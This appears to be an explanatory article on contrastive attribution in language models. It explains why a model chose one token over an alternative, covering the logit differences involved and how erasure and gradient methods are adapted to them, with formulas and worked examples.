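# Contrastive explanations of why a language model chose one token over another

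## Why a prediction is explained against an alternative

A contrastive explanation of a language model's output identifies the parts of the input that led the model to produce one word rather than a specified alternative. It answers "why this word rather than that one?", while an ordinary explanation answers only "why this word?". The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Researchers applied it to text classifiers around 2020 and to language models in 2022, largely because ordinary explanations are not very informative when a model has tens of thousands of words to choose from.

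### How a model arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a number for every token in that vocabulary. A program then picks one token (often the one with the highest number), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The arithmetic at the end of this process is simple, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, set it out for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models. The model looks up a vector for each input token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, which mix information between positions. At the last position this leaves a single vector $h$. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_t$ of its own, and the token's raw score, its logit, is the dot product of the two:

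$$\ell_t = h \cdot w_t$$

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the results add up to 1.

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one input token contributed to a quantity the model computed, such as the logit of the predicted word. In most methods, a positive score means the token raised that quantity, and a negative score means the token lowered it. People usually view the scores as colours over the text.

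Much current work computes such scores for a single output. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks selected tokens of a prompt, measures how much the score of a fixed part of the response drops, and divides that drop among the masked tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) bases its measure on how much more probable a response is with the actual token at a given position than with that position left open. Both methods compare two states of the input for the same output. A contrastive explanation also compares that output with an alternative.

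### The barking dog

The usual example comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022). Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicted "barking". A common attribution method, applied to "barking" alone, put the most weight on "from", the word just before it. In the paper's experiments, the preceding token often received the most weight.

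The word "from" helps explain why the model wrote "barking", because it calls for a verb in "-ing" here, which rules out most of the vocabulary. But it would explain a prediction of "crying" or "walking" equally well, and someone who asks why the model wrote "barking" probably already knew to expect a verb.

Yin and Neubig then compared the predicted word, "barking" (the target), with an alternative (the foil). The prompt word that stood out was "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking". This pattern makes sense given what each pair has in common. Barking and crying are both noises a person might want stopped, so "stop" does little to separate them, whereas "dog" favours barking. Dogs walk as readily as they bark, so "dog" does little to separate those two, but people complain more about barking, so "stop" favours it. "From" helps little in either comparison because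 all three words end in "-ing".

Yin and Neubig's slides list some of the decisions that go into predicting "barking": which part of speech comes next, whether it is an action verb, which inflection it takes, whether the action is something dogs do, and whether it is a bad thing. An ordinary attribution score gives each input word one number for all of these together, even though a word like "dog" may be decisive for one and irrelevant to the rest. "From" matters mainly to grammar, but grammar distinguishes "barking" from nearly everything else in the vocabulary, so that contribution outweighs the subtler ones. A score of, say, 0.2 doesn't show which decisions the word influenced.

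If the foil has the same part of speech and inflection as the target, the explanation doesn't have to account for why the model chose either of those. But a foil such as "of" or "yesterday" differs from "barking" in both grammar and meaning, so the scores would presumably be as mixed as before.

### Lipton's account

Yin and Neubig took the idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the causal view of explanation, on which we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and only a few of them explain anything to a given person. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In a later paper, *Making a Difference*, Lipton attributes much of this to unstated contrasts. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather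 than another country that also had a drought. The government's failure to store food might explain that. Both are causes of the famine, and which one explains it depends on the alternative, or foil. People seldom state the foil, and listeners can guess it wrongly. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, answered "because that's where the money is", as if the question were why he robbed banks rather than something else.

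Lipton considers three accounts of what an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must contain. The simplest account explains P by itself and adds that P ruled out Q. Lipton objects first that P sometimes does not rule out Q. Smith's paresis, a late result of syphilis, did not prevent Jones from getting it too, yet we can sensibly ask why Smith got it rather than Jones. His second objection is that, where P does rule out Q, the account implies that an explanation that works against one foil (the alternative Q) works against all of them. Suppose Johnson wins a race held at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but it can't explain why he won rather than Williams if Williams also runs well in thin air.

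David Lewis proposed instead that an explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. His example was why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, but his wish to see friends does not, since he had friends in Oxford too. Lipton replied by imagining that Oxford had also invited him. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash.

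Lipton himself proposes that the explanation must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. He models this requirement on John Stuart Mill's method for finding causes, which compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not.

The ordinary attribution score for "barking" explains only why the model predicted "barking". If we also used it to explain why the model did not write "crying", we would have to give the same explanation for "walking" and every other word. The word "from" helps explain "barking", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying", because it supports both.

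Lipton's account does not fit language models perfectly, for a reason he gives himself. His difference model works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients, but there is only one case when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls. A language model's prediction resembles the thermometer case because it has one input and one output. However, the model computes a logit for the foil, "crying", in the same pass as the logit for the target, "barking", so both can be analysed in the same way. Lipton also leaves open what to do when several differences favour opposite outcomes. Signed scores can be added up, though the sum could still misdescribe the causes.

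He also gives a practical reason for asking contrastive questions. If a car emits black smoke, a full list of the causes will include many things the car needs to run, and removing one of those could stop the engine from working. The useful question is why the car is smoking rather than running normally. People who debug language models face much the same problem.

### From classifiers to language models

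Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg pointed out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that research on language processing rarely discussed contrastive explanations. In their example, Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but it doesn't explain why he drank water rather than tea.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, developed a method for text classifiers, which assign a text one label from a short list. (They call the target the "fact", as philosophers do.) A classifier computes its scores the same way a language model does in its last step, but with one vector $w$ per label instead of one per token. Label $a$ therefore scores higher than label $b$ exactly when $(w_a - w_b) \cdot h$ is positive. Any part of $h$ perpendicular to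 $w_a - w_b$ contributes equally to both scores. Jacovi and colleagues project $h$ onto the direction of $w_a - w_b$, which removes everything that doesn't affect the choice between $a$ and $b$.

To find out whether some feature of the text matters to the choice, they remove the feature and see what happens. They take the target's share of the probability that target and foil hold between them, before and after the removal, and report the change:

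$$\delta = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b} - \frac{q_a}{q_a + q_b}$$

Here $p$ stands for the probabilities before and $q$ for those after.

One experiment used a classifier that decides whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Earlier work had shown that such models tend to answer "entailment" if all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap from the model's internal vector. The model's preference for "entailment" over the foil changed by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral" and by 0.006 when it was "contradiction". The model therefore uses the overlap almost entirely to tell entailment from neutrality, which an explanation without a foil could not have shown. The removal procedure erases only information that a linear classifier can find in the final layer, so an earlier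 layer may have used the feature even when the change is near zero.

Another experiment masked names and pronouns in short biographies that a model had sorted into 27 professions. Where the model had answered "paralegal", masking lowered that label's probability relative to "attorney" by about 10.5 percentage points, and relative to "composer" by 0.02 points. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The model seems to have used signs of gender to distinguish paralegals from attorneys, whose biographies are otherwise similar, but hardly at all to distinguish paralegals from composers.

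For the entailment model's mistakes, Jacovi and colleagues also compared the words highlighted without a foil with those highlighted for each possible foil. In the examples they print, the highlight without a foil matched one of the contrastive highlights, usually the one for the correct label. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may be a contrastive one with an unstated foil. A reader has a fair chance of guessing that foil from three labels, but almost no chance of guessing it from a language model's whole vocabulary. The foil matters more for language models mainly for this reason, rather than because of any difference in the mathematics.

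Yin and Neubig extended contrastive explanation to language models. They adapted three existing attribution methods to score the target's output minus the foil's, rather than reusing the projection. A later section gives the formulas.

Four years later, Tan and colleagues used the same comparison to study the mistakes of much newer models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, with the wrong token as target and a better one as foil. This approach needs a suitable foil, and often there isn't one. They required that replacing the wrong token with the foil corrected the answer, and that the model clearly preferred the wrong token. They found such a pair in 17% of 300 failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, and in about 41% of 91 failures on mathematics problems. These criteria were deliberately strict, and looser ones would admit more cases. But when a failure builds up over many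 steps, there is no single token to compare with a foil.

### Comparing outputs and changing inputs

Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones by whether the input changes. A contrastive explanation keeps the input fixed and explains why the model predicted the target instead of the foil, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would make the foil more likely. For the input "Can you stop the dog from", a contrastive explanation consists of scores for the six words, with a high score for "dog". A counterfactual explanation might replace "dog" with "baby", if GPT-2 did prefer "crying" after that change.

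Anyone can check a counterfactual explanation by running the edited sentence through the model. But many different edits may produce the same switch, and an edit that changes several words does not show which of them mattered. Contrastive scores cover every word of the original sentence, but checking them requires a separate test.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations can be hard to separate in practice, because several contrastive methods alter the input to get their scores. Erasure deletes or blanks out a word and measures the effect on the target and foil. Jacovi and colleagues also mask words, and Yin and Neubig describe their work as producing counterfactual explanations. However, these methods use the altered text only to compute scores, and the resulting explanation is about the original input.

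### Plausible and faithful explanations

The scores for the dog sentence are plausible, meaning that they agree with what people take to be the relevant evidence. A person would also give "dog" as the reason for "barking" rather than "crying". This does not show that the scores are faithful, which would mean that they agree with what the model used. GPT-2 might have predicted "barking" while relying very little on "dog", and a faulty attribution method could still have marked "dog" as important.

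An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, and it may then be valuable. Tan and colleagues describe a prompt that asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, although "and" would have obeyed the instruction. In the scores for the comma against "and", the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did. Someone who judged the small model's explanation by its plausibility would mark it down for missing the most important word in the prompt. But if the scores are faithful, the explanation correctly shows that the model failed to take that word into account.

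## What the difference between two logits measures

Contrastive methods for language models mostly explain the target's logit minus the foil's. A single logit has no natural zero point, but this difference is the logarithm of the odds of the target against the foil.

### The odds of one word against another

In the ratio of two probabilities at the same position, the softmax sum over the vocabulary cancels:

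$$\frac{p_t}{p_f} = \frac{e^{\ell_t} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}}{e^{\ell_f} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}} = e^{\ell_t - \ell_f}$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$\ell_t - \ell_f = \log p_t - \log p_f$$

A difference of 0 means the target and the foil are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of the target over the foil by about 2.7. A negative difference means the foil is more likely.

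In an invented example, a model given the words "The keys to the cabinet" assigns a logit of 12 to "are", 11 to "were" and 10.5 to "is". With "are" as the target and "is" as the foil, the difference is 1.5. Since $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.5, the model gives "are" about 4.5 times the probability of "is".

Differences in real models can be much larger. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tested a small model, EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, on sentences in which two people go to a house and one gives the other a drink. The model has to name the person who receives it. The right name's logit was 5.26 higher than the wrong one's, which gives odds of about 190 to 1. The model was right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy could barely reveal what helped it, whereas the logit difference could still rise or fall.

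Very small differences mean little, because running the same model at a lower numerical precision can shift them by up to about 0.5. Tan and colleagues therefore analysed only pairs more than 1 logit apart. Many programs divide the logits by a setting called temperature before applying softmax (*Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, 2025), so the odds also depend on that setting. At a temperature of 2, the difference of 1.5 gives odds of only 2.1 to 1.

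### What changes the difference and what doesn't

Suppose the sentence began "Last week" and this raised the logit of "were" from 11 to 13 without affecting the other two. If these three words were the whole vocabulary, the probability of "are" would fall from 0.63 to 0.25, and "were" would become the model's prediction. But "is" would lose probability in the same proportion, so "are" would still be 4.5 times as likely as "is". The table compares this change with three others.

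| Change to the logits | P(are) | P(is) | P(are) − P(is) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| "were" rises by 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| "are" and "is" both rise by 2 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| "are" rises by 1 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| "is" falls by 1 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 2.5 |

Evidence that raises the logits of "are" and "is" by the same amount cancels out of the difference between them. The grammatical contribution of "from" in the dog sentence also cancels, to the extent that it supports "barking" and "crying" equally. The difference therefore doesn't show whether either word is likely. Probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0002 have the same ratio as 0.63 and 0.14, so they give the same logit difference, and a method will produce a contrastive explanation even for two words the model would almost never write.

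*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) argues for cancelling shared evidence in classifiers, and the argument applies equally to a language model's last step. Increasing the weight of one input feature in a linear classifier by the same amount for every class shifts all the logits equally and changes no predictions. But it does change the feature's score for each class, so one can give a feature almost any score for a single class without changing the classifier's predictions. The feature's score for the difference between two classes stays the same.

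Adding a constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and a model's logits can contain a very large constant. GPT-2's logits are often around −100. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tried explaining the raw target logit with AttnLRP, a method that divides an output score among the input tokens. The token scores summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples, as if the text as a whole had made the predicted word less likely, and the method scored 6% on a faithfulness check where chance is about 50%. AttnLRP was mostly explaining the constant, which can be removed by subtracting the average logit of the vocabulary. A logit difference doesn't need this correction because the constant cancels out.

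Some evidence from image classifiers supports this. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated an experiment of Wang and Wang's on nine networks, changing each image's pixels slightly in the direction that an explanation marked as favouring the target class. Changes based on explanations of the target's logit alone raised that logit, but pixels that raise one class's logit often raise its rivals' too. Changes based on explanations of the target's logit minus its strongest rival's raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy.

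Swapping target and foil changes the sign of the difference, and with it the sign of every score. If "keys" scores +2 and "cabinet" −0.6 for "are" rather than "is", they score −2 and +0.6 for "is" rather than "are". The negative scores in a contrastive explanation are thus the case for the foil, and a second explanation with the roles reversed adds nothing. (A method that reports only the size of an effect gives the same scores both ways.)

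The difference doesn't show whether the target went up or the foil went down. In the table, raising "are" by 1 and lowering "is" by 1 both take it to 2.5, though the first helps "are" much more against "were". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to copying a model's internal values from one prompt's run into another's. The copying can damage the model and flatten its probabilities. If the wrong answer was the likely one beforehand, it loses most, and the logit difference improves although nothing has helped the right answer. Erasure can mislead in the opposite direction. If removing a word disrupts the model, the target's lead may shrink, which makes the word seem to have supported the target specifically. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two tokens' log-probabilities separately.

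### Logits or probabilities

Papers on contrastive explanation differ in the quantity they explain. Yin and Neubig define their scores on the model's "output", with the logit as an example. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in their paper on the attribution library *Inseq*, describe the contrastive quantity as a difference of probabilities. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities is exactly their logit difference, but using probabilities instead can change the explanation considerably. In the example above, adding "Last week" lowers P(are) − P(is) from 0.49 to 0.20. An explanation of that quantity would count "Last week" as evidence against choosing "are" over "is", although the phrase only favours "were".

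The reason becomes clear if we ask how the probability of a token $t$ responds to a small change in the input. Writing $\delta$ for the resulting small changes,

$$\delta p_t \approx p_t (1 - p_t) \Big( \delta \ell_t - \sum_{v \neq t} \alpha_v \, \delta \ell_v \Big), \qquad \alpha_v = \frac{p_v}{1 - p_t}$$

The bracket is a contrast between $t$ and a weighted average of all the other tokens, with the most weight on the most likely one. Wang and Wang show that, for a wide range of methods, explaining a probability amounts to this kind of contrast. So an explanation of a single probability already has a foil, but it is a mix of tokens that nobody chose. With the original logits, the foil for "are" is 62% "were" and 38% "is". After "Last week" it is 92% "were", so the explanation is almost entirely about tense.

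Inputs are harder to compare when the foil changes from one to the next. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which tests predictions of how a model responds to internal changes, therefore fixes both tokens before making any change. Otherwise the score could jump just because a different token had become the highest-scoring alternative.

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ in front of the bracket causes another difficulty because it is largest when the probability is one half and nearly vanishes close to 0 or 1. The same increase of 2 logits can therefore add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where the probability started, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the cases. In those cases, probabilities barely moved but logits still did. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024)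 adds that a part of the model that works against an answer is easy to miss when measuring probabilities if the answer's probability is already near 0.

Whether a study measures probability or the logit difference can change what it concludes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In one version of the experiment, the last token of the subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 when they measured probability, but only 1.22 when they measured the logit difference.

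Probabilities have the advantage of showing whether the model is at all likely to write the word. Their difference also always lies between −1 and 1, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives as a reason for reporting it when comparing prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies why models miscount the letters in a word, using the logit difference to see where support for the right number builds up and the probability gap to see how far the final layers override it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. This seems right for the question "why this word rather than that one?", because the logit difference depends only on those two words.

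The target's share of the pair's probability, which Jacovi and colleagues used for classifiers, is a compromise. It is on a probability scale but depends only on the logit difference:

$$\frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_t - \ell_f)}}$$

The share is therefore also unaffected by other words and by evidence that favors both words equally, but it changes less when the logit difference is large in either direction. Increasing the difference from 1.5 to 2.5 logits raises the share from 0.82 to 0.92, while increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the share only from 0.993 to 0.998.

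### One direction in the final layer

Like the classifiers that Jacovi and colleagues studied, a language model reads the preference between two outputs along a single direction in its last step, the target's output vector minus the foil's:

$$\ell_t - \ell_f = h \cdot (w_t - w_f)$$

Suppose vectors had only two coordinates, with $(1, 2)$ for "are", $(1, -1)$ for "is" and $h = (4, 0.5)$. The logits are then 5 and 3.5, a difference of 1.5. The direction $(1, 2) - (1, -1)$ is $(0, 3)$, and its dot product with $h$ is also 1.5. Changing the first coordinate of $h$ from 4 to 10 raises both logits by 6, so their difference stays the same.

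The formula also makes it easy to split the difference into contributions from each layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this to write a logit as a sum of contributions from the layers. Subtracting a layer's contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the target's gives its contribution to the difference. Dividing the difference among the input tokens takes more work and is covered in a later section. Probabilities can't be split this way, because each layer's effect on them depends on what the other layers have added.

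GPT-2 and similar models normalise the running sum before taking the dot product. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes this as subtracting the mean of the sum's coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, and then rescaling and shifting the result. The standard deviation depends on every layer's output, so the contributions add up only if we hold it fixed at its value in that run.

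The output vectors of different pairs of words can differ in roughly the same direction. *All or None* (2024) notes that the vector of "easy" minus that of "easiest" is often roughly parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest". If two such differences were exactly parallel, the log-odds of one pair would be a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other for every input. The explanations of why the model chose "easy" over "easiest" and "lucky" over "luckiest" would then differ only in scale.

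One pair can also combine several distinctions, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. "Are" and "was" differ in both number and tense. Logit differences add up along a chain, so we can separate the two by going through "is":

$$\ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{was}} = (\ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}}) + (\ell_{\text{is}} - \ell_{\text{was}})$$

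The first bracket is about grammatical number and the second is about tense. A score for "are" against "was" mixes the two, much as an ordinary score for "barking" mixes grammar and meaning.

All of this holds only for the vector just before the output step, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states. Earlier layers are far from linear, so the direction shows what the model compares at the output step but not which input words contributed to it.

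### Words of several tokens

A logit belongs to one token at one position, but many words take up several tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains "barking" whole but splits "whimpering" into "wh" and "impering". After "Can you stop the dog from", the model gives "barking" and "wh" a logit each. It gives "impering" a relevant logit only after "wh" has joined the text, which is a different input with a different final vector. Writing $x$ for the prompt and $f_1 f_2$ for the two pieces of the foil,

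$$\log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(f_1 f_2 \mid x)} = \ell_t(x) - \ell_{f_1}(x) - \log p(f_2 \mid x f_1)$$

The softmax sum cancels at the first position but not at the second, where the target has no counterpart. The last term therefore depends on every word that could follow "wh", and no single direction gives the whole difference.

Comparing only the first pieces avoids the problem but changes the question, since "wh" may also begin "whining". If "barking" leads "wh" by 1 logit and "impering" follows "wh" a tenth of the time, "barking" is about 2.7 times as likely as "wh" and 27 times as likely as "whimpering". If the target and foil begin with the same piece, their first logits are identical and there is nothing to explain until the next position.

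Alternatives are easier to group when each is one token long. *Rule vs. Consequence* adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for their opposites, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. All eight probabilities come from the softmax at the same position, so its denominator still cancels.

To handle longer text, a method can score each token given the ones before it, as *DeltaTrace* does for a single response. If a method did this for both a target and a foil, the later tokens in each continuation would depend on different text, and the scores would have to cover words like "wh" that the foil supplied. Studies of translation, where the words of interest are often split into several tokens, have tried different ways of scoring whole words. Tan and colleagues kept to single tokens and left contrasts between phrases or reasoning steps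 to future work.

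## Gradient and erasure scores for the logit difference

Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods: erasure, gradient times input and gradient norm. Each starts from one number at the model's output, which can be either a logit or a logit difference. Attention weights, which record how much each position in a transformer draws on the others, are harder to adapt. They are the same whichever output word we ask about, so subtracting the foil's weights from the target's would give zero.

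### Erasure

A language model receives each token as a vector, called its embedding. Yin and Neubig erase a token by setting its whole vector to zero, then measure how far the output falls. If $\ell_t(x)$ is the target's logit for the full input and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ zeroed, the ordinary erasure score is

$$S_E(x_i) = \ell_t(x) - \ell_t(x_{\neg i})$$

The contrastive score subtracts the same quantity for the foil:

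$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(\ell_t(x) - \ell_t(x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(\ell_f(x) - \ell_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

The first bracket is what the target loses when the token goes, and the second is what the foil loses. Rearranging the terms shows that the score is also the fall in the logit difference:

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(\ell_t(x) - \ell_f(x)\big) - \big(\ell_t(x_{\neg i}) - \ell_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

Take the invented example of "The keys to the cabinet" again, with "are" as the target and "is" as the foil. Suppose that zeroing the two nouns in turn gives these logits:

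| Input | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| "keys" zeroed | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| "cabinet" zeroed | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary erasure gives "cabinet" a score of 12 − 8 = 4 and "keys" a score of 12 − 9 = 3, so it ranks "cabinet" higher. Erasing "cabinet" also lowers the logit of "is" by 4, while erasing "keys" raises it by 0.5. The contrastive scores are therefore 4 − 4 = 0 for "cabinet" and 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5 for "keys".

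The ordinary score for "cabinet" reflects a real effect. Without that word the text reads "The keys to the", which calls for a noun, so "cabinet" helps explain why the model wrote a verb, but not why the verb was plural. The score of 3.5 for "keys" is a change in log odds. With "keys" in place, "are" is about 4.5 times as likely as "is", and without it, "is" is about 7.4 times as likely as "are". The word therefore multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33.

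Ordinary erasure of a raw logit also counts any shift that affects the whole vocabulary equally, which cancels out of the contrastive score.

The zero vector is a problem for both versions because every input vector in training came from the model's table of tokens, which doesn't include a vector of zeros. The model's response may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the loss of the word. Deleting "keys" isn't obviously better, since this leaves "The to the cabinet" and moves every later word one position earlier.

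The attribution library Inseq calls its version of erasure "occlusion" and by default replaces the erased token with the token for an unknown word, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*. The library also offers a method called ReAGent, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives from a language model, partly to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that zero vectors create. The score then depends on the alternative. If "doors" replaces "keys", the subject is still plural and the preference for "are" may barely change, whereas "key" could reverse it. "Key" is therefore probably the better replacement for measuring the effect of the plural. No replacement shows the effect of "keys" compared with nothing at all, because the model has no input that means "nothing here".

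Erasure scores also don't have to add up to the logit difference. The two nouns score 3.5 and 0, and the logit difference is 1.5, but the scores of the remaining words need not total −2. Each score is measured by erasing one word while keeping all the others, so evidence that two words share may not show up in either word's score.

### Gradient times input

Gradient methods avoid the extra runs by estimating what a change to the input would do. The gradient of the target's logit with respect to a token's vector is a list of rates, one for each coordinate:

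$$g_t(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} \ell_t(x)$$

A rate of 2 means that a tiny increase in that coordinate raises the logit by about twice as much. Software computes these rates by working backwards from the output through the layers, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every input token.

Zeroing token $i$ moves its vector by $-x_i$. If the rates stayed constant all the way to zero, the logit would change by $-g_t(x_i) \cdot x_i$, which is a fall of $g_t(x_i) \cdot x_i$. This is the gradient times input score, and the contrastive version uses the gradient of the logit difference:

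$$S_{GI}(x_i) = g_t(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = \big(g_t(x_i) - g_f(x_i)\big) \cdot x_i$$

Multiplying out the second formula gives the target's ordinary score minus the foil's, as with erasure. Suppose "keys" has the vector $(1, 3)$, and its gradient is $(2, 1)$ for the logit of "are" and $(2, -1)$ for the logit of "is". The ordinary scores are 2 + 3 = 5 for "are" and 2 − 3 = −1 for "is". The difference between the gradients is $(0, 2)$, and its dot product with $(1, 3)$ is 6, which equals 5 − (−1).

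This score predicts that zeroing "keys" would lower the logit difference by 6, but in the erasure example it fell by 3.5. The two scores could easily disagree in a real model too, because the gradient changes as the token's vector moves toward zero. They can even disagree about the sign. For example, suppose a token's vector is a single number $x$ and the logit difference is $3x - x^2$. At $x = 2$ the difference is 2, and zeroing the token would remove all of it, so erasure gives a score of +2. But the gradient at that point is $3 - 2x = -1$, so gradient times input gives −2. Increasing $x$ slightly would lower the logit difference, even though the token as a whole raises it.

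*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) states this limitation generally: gradient methods explain a logit's derivatives, which describe the effect of slight changes, rather than the logit itself.

Integrated gradients is a well-known remedy. It averages the gradient over many points between a baseline input (often all zeros) and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In the one-number example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1, so the score is 2, the same as for erasure. With several tokens, the method moves all of them together from the baseline to the real input, and the scores add up to the resulting change in the output, apart from a small numerical error. The method applies to a logit difference in the same way. Arras and colleagues left it out of their comparison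 because it needs extra runs and because the user must choose a baseline and a number of steps, usually without a known right answer to check these choices against.

Gradient times input also works on the vectors inside a model. Sarti and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements, such as one about the Eiffel Tower's location, with the right answer ("Paris") as target and a wrong one ("Rome") as foil. They multiplied the contrastive gradient by the internal vector at each position and layer. On average, the scores closely matched the results of an earlier study that had corrupted the subject's vectors and then restored the model's internal values piece by piece. The match is encouraging because the earlier study measured the effects of actual changes, but it holds for averages over many sentences, and the scores could still be well off for any one of them.

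### Gradient norm

Gradient norm ignores the token's own vector and measures only the size of the gradient:

$$S_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g_t(x_i) \rVert_1$$

$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g_t(x_i) - g_f(x_i) \rVert_1$$

The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of the coordinates, so the contrastive score measures sensitivity. If each coordinate of the token's vector moves by at most a tiny amount $\epsilon$, the logit difference changes by at most about $\epsilon$ times the score.

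The contrastive score is the norm of the difference between the target's and foil's gradients. Here the gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ differ by $(0, 2)$, which has $L_1$ norm 2. The first coordinate affects both logits equally and cancels, while the second affects them in opposite directions. Subtracting the ordinary scores would instead give 0, since both gradients have norm 3, as if "keys" had no bearing on the choice between "are" and "is".

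The order of the two steps therefore matters, and the two ordinary scores alone are not enough to calculate the contrastive gradient norm. If both ordinary norms are 3, the contrastive score can be anywhere from 0, when the gradients are identical, to 6, when they are exactly opposed.

Gradient norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token favours the target or the foil. Yin and Neubig describe the contrastive version as showing how much a token influences the model to raise the target's probability while lowering the foil's, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. If a small step in one direction favours "are", the same step in the opposite direction favours "is" by about as much, and the norm doesn't distinguish between them. Swapping target and foil leaves every score unchanged, so a high score for "cabinet" could mean that the word supports "are" or that it nearly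 made the model write "is". Yin and Neubig left gradient norm out of their study with human users for this reason, though they included it in their tests on grammar.

A low score can also mislead. In the one-number example, a token at $x = 1.5$ has a gradient of 0, so both gradient methods score it 0, even though zeroing it would remove the entire logit difference of 2.25. Gradients also describe the effect of small changes to a token's vector, which don't correspond to changes of wording. GPT-2 has about 50,000 token vectors, and moving slightly away from the one for "keys" doesn't lead to another word. Gradients may avoid the all-zero input, but they still describe the model's behaviour on inputs that never occurred in training.

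### How many runs each method needs

Researchers often measure the compute these methods need by counting passes through the model. A forward pass computes the logits from the input, and a backward pass computes the gradients of an output with respect to the input.

Making a score contrastive adds almost no computation when there is one target and one foil. The gradient methods subtract the foil's logit from the target's and then use a single backward pass. Erasure uses one forward pass for the full input and one more for each token, and each of these passes already produces the foil's logit because it produces logits for the whole vocabulary. The table gives the number of passes for an input of $n$ tokens, with one target and either one foil or $F$ foils.

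| Method | One foil | $F$ foils |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, $F$ backward |
| Integrated gradients with $k$ steps | $k$ forward, $k$ backward | $k$ forward, $kF$ backward |
| Erasure | $n + 1$ forward | $n + 1$ forward |

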